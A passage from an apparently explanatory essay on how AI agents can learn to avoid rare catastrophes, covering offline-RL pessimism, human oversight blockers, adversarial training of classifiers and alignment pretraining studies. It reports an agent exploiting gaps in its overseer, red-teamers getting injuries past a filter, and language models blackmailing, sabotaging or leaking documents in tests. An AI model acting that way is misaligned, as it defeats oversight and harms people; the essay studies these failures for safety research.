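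These rules work best against harms that are common at the tested dose. TGN1412 injured all six men who received it, so one sentinel would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But a single sentinel would miss a one-in-1,000 reaction 999 times out of 1,000. Even if six volunteers have no reaction, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is still 39%.

Stopping also works only if it happens before the damage is done. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that had seemed safe in animals at 100 times the human dose and had at first shown no liver toxicity in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity in the thirteenth week, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Other patients developed severe liver damage even after stopping. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants.

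### Side effects found after approval

Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 would develop liver failure. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval, and add warnings or withdraw the drug if necessary.

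*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2011 and 2020 through a faster process that allows less complete evidence. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them. Most of these actions were new warnings. Six drugs received a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. These figures show how much regulators can still learn after a drug is in use. They do not show that the approvals were mistakes, since patients with advanced cancer may reasonably accept less certainty in exchange for earlier treatment. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems after drugs reach the market.

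Surveillance also needs a comparison group. Suppose 100 people in a million develop liver failure each year without taking a drug, and 200 in a million do while taking it. A company that follows only its own patients will see 200 cases per million and may not know that the drug caused half of them. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* could draw no comparative conclusion about safety because none of the studies it examined had a comparison group. AI developers can avoid this problem more easily than drug companies by leaving a random share of servers on the old version.

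### What carries over to AI agents

Developers can copy much of this approach. They can give a new agent to a few users first, decide in advance which events will make them stop, and wait for problems to appear before giving it to more people. The wait should depend on how long the harm takes to show. If nobody opens a backup until the main copy fails, a week without complaints is weak evidence that the agent hasn't destroyed any backups.

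The practice of starting with a small dose is harder to apply to AI agents. A small dose of a drug often causes a milder version of the harm that a large dose would cause. The European Medicines Agency tells researchers setting the size of each dose increase to consider how reliably they can detect adverse effects before serious or irreversible ones develop. Deleting a storage volume has no milder version to detect first, but developers can limit the agent's permissions or start on servers that have a second copy, so that a mistake is only a nuisance. This gives advance warning only if the agent makes the same mistakes under these safeguards as it would without them.

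A staged release reduces the number of disasters but does not prevent them. Suppose a supplier lets 10 customers make one deletion each, then 100, then 1,000 and then 10,000, and stops after any stage in which a customer loses a backup. Each deletion independently carries the usual one-in-1,000 risk of such a loss. On average, customers will lose about 4.3 backups, compared with 11 if all 11,110 started at once. The first three stages have a 33% chance of passing without a loss, and customers in the last stage will then probably lose about ten backups. The chance that the whole release causes no loss is about one in 67,000.

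Medicine openly accepts some harm in exchange for warnings that protect others. A stopping rule takes effect only after somebody has had a bad reaction, and surveillance finds a side effect only after it has harmed patients. The Royal Statistical Society's working party called for public debate about the maximum acceptable risk to healthy volunteers, which implies that some risk is acceptable. That is reasonable when the first injury affects one person and the warning protects thousands of others. But if the first failure would irreparably harm everyone, the warning would come too late to protect anyone.

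## Avoiding actions the data do not cover

The company cannot tell from Log 2 whether deletion destroys a backup once in 1,000 uses or three times in 100, but an agent choosing only between archiving, asking and deleting may choose the same way in either case. The agent is better off than in the "Heaven or Hell" problem because it has familiar actions to fall back on.

### Scoring actions by the worst the data allow

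Pessimism means scoring each action by the worst value consistent with the data, then taking the action with the highest score. Suppose, as before, that a deletion saves $100 and a lost backup costs $50,000. Archiving saves $20 and asking a person saves $5. In both logs, the old policy archived in about 90,000 alerts and asked a person in about 10,000. We can set the worst risk for each action at the 95% upper bound from the rule of three, or at 100% if the log has no examples of the action.

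| Action | Score from Log 1 | Score from Log 2 | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | $18 | $18 | $20 |
| Ask | −$10 | −$10 | $5 |
| Delete | −$49,900 | −$1,400 | $50 |

The agent archives in both cases, although neither log contains a lost backup. It rejects deletion whenever the upper bound on the risk is above about 0.16%, so a bound of 3% leads to the same choice as a bound of 100%. An agent that relied on the average outcome in Log 2 would value deletion at $100 and delete at every alert.

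Deletion is worth $50 on average, so a company that can absorb occasional large losses gives up an average of $30 per alert by archiving instead. Deletion's pessimistic score would exceed archiving's only after about 1,840 deletions without a loss, and there is an 84% chance that so many deletions would destroy at least one backup. Asking also scores poorly, only because the old policy seldom did it. Pessimism penalizes actions with few records even when they are harmless, so engineers have to specify separately that asking a question can't destroy a backup.

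### Why data on one good policy can be enough

Let *R*(*a*) be the true value of an action and *L*(*a*) a lower bound on it. The pessimistic learner picks the action *â* with the highest lower bound. For any other action *c*,

*R*(*â*) ≥ *L*(*â*) ≥ *L*(*c*)

The first step holds because *L* is a valid lower bound, and the second because the learner picked the highest one. It follows that

*R*(*c*) − *R*(*â*) ≤ *R*(*c*) − *L*(*c*)

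The learner's loss compared with *c* therefore depends only on how precisely the log measures *c*. If *c* is archiving, the loss is at most $1.67 per alert, however little the log contains about everything else.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the best-known result of this kind for tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step and subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, with larger penalties where the data are sparser. Its loss depends on how well the data cover the path the best policy would take, not other paths. Without the penalty, a bad action that appears in the log only a few times, with lucky results, can mislead the learner. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and the 100 clean deletions in Log 2 are an example.

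According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they do not cover the best possible policy. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes this as changing the goal from finding the optimal policy to learning one comparable to the policy that produced the data.

One common measure of coverage is *C*, the largest ratio of how often the comparison policy takes an action in a situation to how often the log contains that action there. The guaranteed error is proportional to √(*C*/*n*) for *n* records. For a policy that always archives, *C* is about 1.1 in both logs. For the company's target policy, it is 100 in Log 2 and infinite in Log 1. In long tasks, *C* can be far smaller than the products of weights used in importance sampling, because the log only has to contain the individual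 steps, not the whole sequence.

These guarantees hold only if the penalties are as large as the errors, the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, and the learner's model can represent the values it estimates. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that under weaker assumptions about the model, matching an arbitrary well-covered policy can be hard. The survey reports that a practical version of one leading pessimistic algorithm for deep neural networks uses an update rule that breaks the theoretical guarantee.

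### When the log does not record the harm

The theory ranks policies by the reward in the log. If that reward leaves out the harm, extra data can make the learner more dangerous. Suppose the company's log records only the money saved, and the learner knows that savings always lie between $0 and $100. Each of the 100 deletions in Log 2 saved $100, so a standard 95% lower bound on the average saving from deleting is $88. A pessimistic learner would therefore delete at every alert. Given Log 1, which contains no deletions, the same learner would archive, because it must allow for the possibility that deleting saves nothing.

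The guarantee is about safety only if the comparison policy is good by a measure that includes the catastrophe. The company can include the catastrophe by adding the $50,000 loss to the outcomes the learner must consider possible, as in the table, but only if someone has thought of that loss. Alternatively, it can choose a comparison policy that people have independent reasons to trust, such as one without permission to delete.

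### Keeping to the old policy

One simple approach is to change such a policy only where the log has enough examples. If the company requires 1,000 logged uses before it changes how often the agent takes an action, the agent may archive more and ask less, but it must keep deleting in 0.1% of alerts, in the same situations as before. The risk from those deletions is still at most 0.003% per alert, the bound that 100,000 clean alerts support. The company can apply this rule without any recorded failures and without measuring the risk of a single deletion.

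*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes a more flexible version called relative pessimism, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with a baseline. The learner can choose the baseline at no loss, so it chooses another policy only if that policy improves on the baseline even in the worst case.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. The system flags an arrestee as likely to commit a violent crime if the person has at least four points on a scale based on age, charges and past convictions. It never flags anyone with fewer points, so positivity fails completely. An experiment randomized whether the judge saw the system's output in 1,891 cases,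 109 of which led to a new violent crime, and this let the researchers estimate the effect of showing the output at each number of points. They assumed the effect changes gradually with the points, worked out the worst effect each alternative threshold could have, and picked the threshold with the best worst case.

If a violent crime is considered less than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the method raises the threshold to six points, which removes 95% of the flags. At 11 times or more, it keeps the old rule. "Safe" in this study means no worse than the old rule by a chosen measure of average harm, and the method is safe in this sense only if the assumption about gradual change is right. The researchers used a rule of thumb to set the maximum rate of change at three times the largest difference between neighboring estimates. A catastrophe is far more than 11 times as bad as a false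 alarm, so a method like this will usually keep the old rule when the danger is a catastrophe.

The fallback needs no recorded failures, but the researchers used recorded crimes to justify a change. They also measured how much improvement caution gave up in an artificial example where the best policy was known. That policy would have improved outcomes by 4.2%, while the cautious one improved them by 2.5%.

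### Estimating danger during learning

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained critics to overestimate this probability. Training fits the critic to recorded failures while raising its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the record. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more dangerous than familiar ones. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

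The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. It reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents performed about as well or better. Some failures remained even when the researchers set the permitted probability of failure to zero, mainly because the critics were inaccurate early in training. These are old results on simulated robots, and the critics still need observed failures to learn from.

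Training on a log without failures would still penalize unfamiliar actions, and that penalty might be enough to stop an agent from deleting. But the critic's output would then reflect only how unusual an action is, not how likely it is to cause a disaster.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, relied on failures even more directly. Their agents stored each catastrophic action and its situation in a shared table, and no agent could repeat it. This could work for a fleet of cars, where one crash might prevent many others, but a catastrophe must happen before each entry is added. As with medical dead-ends, it is also hard to know which action caused the catastrophe. Shperberg and colleagues assumed that the agent learns this at once, and suggested that simulators or accident investigators could supply the information in practice.

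A more recent method penalizes harm to individuals. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count an action as harmful to a person if the outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action, such as a milder treatment. They subtract a multiple of the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome and then train a policy on the result. In the simplest version of their model, the harm rate is

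Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / σ)

Here *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes of the action and the reference action, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes for the same person. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. σ depends on how closely a person's two outcomes are correlated, which no one can learn from any data, so the researchers tried several values.

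In a test on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a policy trained without the penalty had an estimated harm rate of 0.268 and an average outcome of 6.06. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on the size of the penalty and the assumed correlation. The average outcome fell to between 4.90 and 5.70, a loss of 6% to 19%.

The method needs outcomes that vary enough to reveal harm. In Log 2, deletion always saved $100 and archiving always saved $20, so the estimated chance that deletion turns out worse than archiving is zero. Log 1 contains no deletions, so the method cannot estimate this chance from it.

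### Learning from successes

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) came close to learning only from tasks that went well. They studied tasks that end in either success or failure, and called an action catastrophic if even a perfect policy could not succeed after it. This is a much weaker use of the word than elsewhere in the field, since it covers any unrecoverable mistake in a task, such as a robot failing to pick up an object. They called all other actions feasible. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible. When an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell which action caused the failure, so they left all its actions unlabeled.

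They proved that a policy's success rate over *T* steps is at least

1 − *T* × (ε + *c*)

where ε is the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and *c* is the largest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible one. If ε is 0.001 and luck plays no part, a 20-step task succeeds at least 98% of the time.

To compare policies, they used the network inside each one that predicts how likely an action is to lead to success. Their best score was the network's average prediction for actions from successful attempts, minus its average for all actions in the data. They tested it on 15 robot-control models whose real success rates in grasping objects ranged from 17% to 91%. The score's ranking closely matched the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier measure. It worked less well in games where chance mattered more.

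The method labels only successes, but it needs failures in the data. In the grasping data, 60% of the attempts failed. If every attempt had succeeded, the two averages would be the same and every policy would score zero. The definition also excludes rare dangers. Deletion usually works, so it counts as feasible. Its one-in-1,000 risk belongs to *c*, the part due to bad luck, which the score does not estimate.

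### Learning from what people never do

The actions that competent people avoid also provide evidence of danger. An analyst can predict how often people would take each action if they cared only about finishing the task quickly and cheaply. If people take an action far less often than predicted, they probably have another reason to avoid it, and the analyst can add a rule against it.

Suppose experienced administrators handled 300 alerts in which deleting the oldest volume would have been the quickest solution, and never did so. If they were willing to delete in even 1% of such cases, the chance of seeing no deletions would be only about 5%. The records therefore strongly suggest that the administrators avoid deletion, even though they contain no failures. Log 1 doesn't support the same conclusion, because it shows only that the old agent never deleted, and the agent may have lacked permission.

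Inferring that an action is dangerous because people avoided it requires that they could have taken it, had a reason to, and understood the danger, perhaps from failures elsewhere. Even then, the records do not show why they avoided it, so a rule learned this way may forbid too much. The administrators, for example, may have avoided deletion because of an accounting requirement. The method also gives no information about actions people could never take, such as sending a command to 10,000 servers within a second.

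### Objections to staying with familiar actions

This caution works only if the agent can detect when its data are thin. Jin and colleagues could calculate a suitable penalty for models in which an action's value is a weighted sum of known features. There is no such simple calculation for a large neural network, which can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case. Engineers can partly avoid the problem with cruder measures, such as blocking any command the agent has run fewer than 1,000 times. This rule does not depend on the network's estimate of its own accuracy, but it treats all uses of a deletion command alike, including deletions of volumes that have no backup.

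The agent also needs something safe to do instead. The methods above use the old policy, a separate default policy, or whichever action looks least dangerous, and none of these is always safe. If the disk agent does nothing, the disk fills up and the server may crash. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a railway crossing. Designers can often build and test a safe default for a narrow system, for example by keeping spare storage that the agent can switch on. This is harder for a system that does many kinds of work, because no single default suits them all. Asking a person is the most general option, but it works only if someone answers in time.

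A familiar action can become dangerous when circumstances change. Suppose the company installs a new system that erases archived files after 30 days. The agent has archived 90,000 times without harm, so archiving still gets a high score, even though it is now the most dangerous thing the agent does. Pessimism helps only if the recorded context shows the change. The agent then has no data on archiving under the new system and should treat archiving as untried. Recording every detail would make every situation look new to the agent, so someone has to decide which details matter enough to record.

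The most serious objection for advanced AI is that people want a more capable system because it does things the old one didn't. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) divides the loss of a pessimistic policy into the value of the actions it rules out, the errors in its estimates, and the effect of the pessimism. A longer log from the same old policy can reduce the estimation errors, but it won't recover the value of actions the policy never took.

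The theory allows some novelty because the data need to cover only individual steps, not whole sequences. A system can therefore combine familiar steps into a plan that nobody has tried. For example, it could read a log file, compare two folders and move a file in an order that appears nowhere in the records. This helps less when the combination itself creates the danger, or when the system writes new programs, since almost every program is then a new action. Engineers could group programs by what they can change, then allow new ones that can only read data and block new ones that can delete it. The system would keep much of its usefulness, but the engineers would be relying on their own knowledge of what deletion can do.

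## Learning from judgements and descriptions of dangerous actions

An agent that only repeats familiar actions never discovers which unfamiliar ones are dangerous, but people can often tell it. An engineer can read a description of the disk agent deleting the company's only backup and label it catastrophic without the agent having to delete anything. Researchers have tried several ways of turning such judgements into training data.

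### Training on catastrophes that never happened

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model of learning built on this idea. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A judge, such as a quality analyst at the company, can say whether any transcript is catastrophic. The transcript doesn't have to come from a real episode, so the agent can start learning about danger before it takes its first real action. Once the agent is at work, it cannot consult the judge, because an analyst has no time to review every step. A single catastrophic transcript from a real episode counts as complete failure.

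Even if the company has only Log 1, it can write as many imaginary deletions as it wants and have a judge label them, much as clinicians can annotate treatments a patient never received.

Before each real episode, training repeats two steps.

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the judge label the transcripts.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1. Otherwise, start the real episode.

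This process ends if the agent is a competent learner. The number of catastrophic transcripts it needs is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

The search in step 1 is the obstacle, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe an alert, there are about a million possible alerts and about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of ten alerts, which is too many for any computer to try.

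Christiano suggested replacing the full search with an adversary, a second AI system that plays the part of the environment. The agent and the adversary take turns, and the adversary earns +1 if the resulting transcript is catastrophic and −1 if it is not. The agent trains on the games it loses. Once the adversary has failed in a fixed number of games in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode. The hope is that if an adversary trained to cause a catastrophe can't do so, real circumstances won't either. This is a form of adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that make a system fail and training the system on them.

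An adversary can easily miss rare triggers. Suppose the agent has a fault that makes it delete the backup whenever an alert contains a particular ten-digit number. An adversary that tries 1,000 numbers at random has a one in ten million chance of finding the right one. The real environment may still produce the number, for instance if it is the serial number of a new disk. Christiano did not think adversarial training would be enough by itself.

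### Judging decisions as well as outcomes

The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. One objection is that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes. For example, a fire could destroy the backup while the agent is archiving old files. The search would find that transcript, and training on it would teach the agent not to archive. The search would then find a transcript in which the fire starts while the agent is asking a person for help, and so on without end.

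Designers can avoid this by limiting what the environment may do, or by having the judge assess the agent's decision as well as the result. Christiano's definition already points toward the second solution. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrously bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could fairly expect it to cope with them. The fire doesn't count because the agent made no such decision.

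An agent trained on these judgements learns to avoid decisions that a competent judge would recognize as disastrous, which may not include every disastrous decision. If the disk agent's alert lists the number of copies of each volume, the judge can forbid deleting a volume that has only one. But if nothing in the alert distinguishes the fatal deletion from the 999 harmless ones, the judge has to label them all the same way. The judge can forbid them all and give up the benefit of deletion, or allow them all and accept one lost backup in every 1,000 deletions. Choosing between these means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for that the judge needs an estimate of the risk.

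### Labels for imagined behavior

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) tested ReQueST, a method that trains on judgements of imaginary events. A neural network first learns from recorded data to simulate how the environment responds to actions, which lets it generate imaginary sequences of events. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. The final agent uses the simulator and the reward model to plan its actions.

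The program does not pick sequences at random. It searches for the sequence τ that maximizes

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

where *p*(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to the learned simulator, and *J*(τ) is a measure of how useful the user's labels would be. Reddy and colleagues used four such measures. The first favors sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The second favors sequences that the reward model scores highly, so that the user can catch behavior that only looks good to the model. The third favors low scores, which adds examples of danger, and the fourth favors sequences unlike any the user has already labeled. The constant λ determines how realistic the sequences must be.

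In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square map with a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right. ReQueST's reward model recognized 100% of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Other agents, which could ask only about positions they had visited, recognized none of the unsafe positions and entered the trap in 75% of runs.

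Reddy and colleagues designed this task partly as a sanity check. They set λ to zero, which let the program ask about any point on the map, and they expected that setting to work best. The user was another program that always knew the right label. In a car-racing game, where unrealistic images could be hard for a person to interpret, the method did best when the sequences had to be realistic. An informative question about a catastrophe may therefore be hard for a human judge to answer. The simulator also needs data. The researchers collected theirs through random movement, which can itself be dangerous, but they noted that safe demonstrations by experts could be used instead.

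Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with real people in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the platform, and their recordings were used to train the simulator. Feedback on imaginary sequences took only another ten hours. For each short video, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was, with negative values when the agent was near the edge.

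A standard reinforcement-learning agent learned to collect all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's agent collected two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. All of those falls were mistakes the contractors made while recording. The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained everything, using new feedback on new videos. The agent was about as safe as before.

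That last result is unusually close to learning about a catastrophe without observing one, since the data contained no falls. But the contractors already knew what a cliff was, and they could mark a position as dangerous before anyone fell. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such lead-up. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its grip. Deleting a volume is similar, because a single command turns a safe state into a disaster. For such cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the simulator might learn from low-stakes versions of the event, such as dropping plastic cups. For the disk agent, that would mean deleting volumes that nobody needs.

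### Blocking attempts as they happen

A human judge can also work in real time, as in the blocking scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested in Pong, Road Runner and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the forbidden act was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

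When blocking stopped and only a penalty remained, the Pong agent occasionally made the forbidden move again, probably because its network kept forgetting to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues tracked the probability that a trained network assigned to the move. Even after the agent had mastered the game, this probability drifted between one in a billion and 30%. For networks like these, judgements during training are not enough, and something has to keep checking the agent afterwards. In their scheme, the Blocker does this permanently.

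A permanent check can fail if the agent gains by getting past it. In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for millions of frames, but after about 16 million the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to wait for its pursuer to kill it in the top right corner of the screen, a situation the Blocker failed to classify as dangerous. The extra points were enough to lead the agent to this mistake, though nobody had designed it to look for one. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

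The researchers also limited themselves to catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. An overseer who sees only the final command cannot stop a catastrophe that became unavoidable hundreds of steps earlier.

### Looking for failures on purpose

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a sentence describing an injury to a story character as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier rejected any sentence that it scored as too likely to describe an injury. The researchers paid people to act as adversaries by looking for failures, which were injuries that the classifier let through.

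The first classifier learned from 166,210 labeled pieces of fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, most of them meant to get an injury past the classifier. In the second, another language model paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

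| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training made failures about twice as hard to find, but contractors could still find one in under an hour. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In one attack on the original classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst attack in a small sample against the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But the researchers found more direct injuries when they used the tool themselves, with different tricks from the contractors'. So a classifier that resists one group of attackers may still be weak against another.

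The test on ordinary stories couldn't distinguish the two classifiers. Two misses in 2,447 injuries are consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.26%, at 95% confidence, and the researchers would have needed a far larger sample to detect an improvement. So they also measured reliability by how long it takes to find a failure. This works even when ordinary testing almost never produces a failure, but it doesn't show how often failures will happen in use.

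Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The final classifier rejected a sentence if it estimated more than a 0.18% chance of injury, and readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences does little damage to a story because it can continue in many other ways. The disk agent, however, has only three actions, and a company might not accept a monitor that blocked a quarter of the agent's harmless actions.

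Ziegler and colleagues used a small classifier with 304 million parameters, and today's models would probably make far fewer such mistakes. But the team expected larger models to have the same basic problem, because people would still understand some things that the models don't.

### What a mentor can guarantee

The agents in these experiments became safer, but with no guarantee of how safe they would be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove a guarantee for a different source of judgement, a mentor who shows the agent the right action when it asks. The agent never observes how risky an action is, so the guarantee holds even if the data contain no catastrophes or near misses.

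The agent reaches each round only if it has survived the ones before, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances in each round. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, its average risk per round can be only about one in a million. The theorem must therefore limit the total risk over all the rounds.

Plaut and colleagues needed further conditions, because an agent with a mentor must in general either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. To prove this, they describe each situation with a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and one is slightly risky, but which is which varies from section to section, so the mentor's advice in one section is useless in the others.

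Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about half of them. With *L* = 1 in the local generalization assumption, a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of survival is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would have survived for certain.

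The positive result does not cover mentors as complicated as this one. The agent must know in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough to learn from examples. If no small group of situations can suddenly become very common, the set must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

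The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. Occasionally, in randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that predicted the wrong answer. In other rounds it picks an action using the weighted policies, then checks whether the mentor ever chose that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the harm each mistake can do. As the number of planned rounds grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

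Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper extends this to irreversible environments like the one in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent now has to earn rewards as well as survive. The same algorithm works because an agent that rarely makes a fatal mistake spends nearly all its time in the kinds of situations the mentor would have reached. If its total extra risk over *T* steps is at most *R*, and each reward is between 0 and 1, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1) × *R*. The average shortfall per step is then at most about *R*, which shrinks to zero as *T* grows.

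The cost grows very quickly with *n*, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The guaranteed number of questions in *T* steps is proportional to

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

The agent can rely only on advice about nearby situations, so it needs enough examples to cover the space, and that number grows exponentially with the space's dimension. The table ignores constants and shows how long a task must be before the guarantee allows the agent to ask for advice in only one step out of ten.

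| Measurements describing a situation | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10²² |
| 100 | 10²⁰² |

At one step per second, 10²² steps would take about 300 trillion years. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from existing data could greatly improve the bounds, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

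### What language models learn from text

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, including accident reports, safety manuals and stories about AI systems that turn on people. This text describes far more dangers than any mentor could explain. The model can therefore probably recognize that deleting the only backup would be a disaster, but its developers still have to make sure that it uses this knowledge when it acts as an agent.

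Text about dangerous AI can also teach a model to be dangerous. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about the behavior of AI systems. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Both effects weakened but persisted after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Training a model on thousands of stories about AI agents wiping servers might therefore make it more dangerous, unless the stories also show agents that recognize the danger and refuse.

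*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of written training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives the average rate of these acts across the three tests after different kinds of training.

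| Added training data | Amount | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios similar to the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model explaining its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only a little, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice data were the most efficient, although in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. The quality of the writing mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%,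 close to where it started.

In a separate comparison, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the Pong agents forgot their penalties.

The most important comparison used tests unlike the training data. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test reduced misbehavior on that test but not in a broader automated audit. The advice data gave the best overall result on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data too similar to a test makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A company that trained its disk agent on 10,000 invented backup disasters might likewise get a perfect score on similar scenarios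 but learn little about what the agent would do with a customer's encryption keys.

The results may not carry over to every model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on written constitutions and ran a slightly modified version of the same family of agent tests. None of the models blackmailed anyone, and the original and trained models chose a lethal action in 2 of 1,676 samples, so the test had little room to show an improvement. Two of the trained versions each sent confidential documents to an outside address in one sample, while the original model declined when given the same prompt. These two samples show that training on good principles doesn't rule out such acts, but they don't prove that the training caused the leaks.

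All of these tests also concern dangers that people have already described. Blackmail, sabotage and leaks appear in many books and news reports, so a model can learn what they are and why they are wrong. A model might extend the underlying principles to a harm that nobody has written about, and the success of the advice data suggests it sometimes would. But researchers can't test this directly, because somebody has to think of a harm before anyone can write a test for it.

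### When the judge does not recognize the danger

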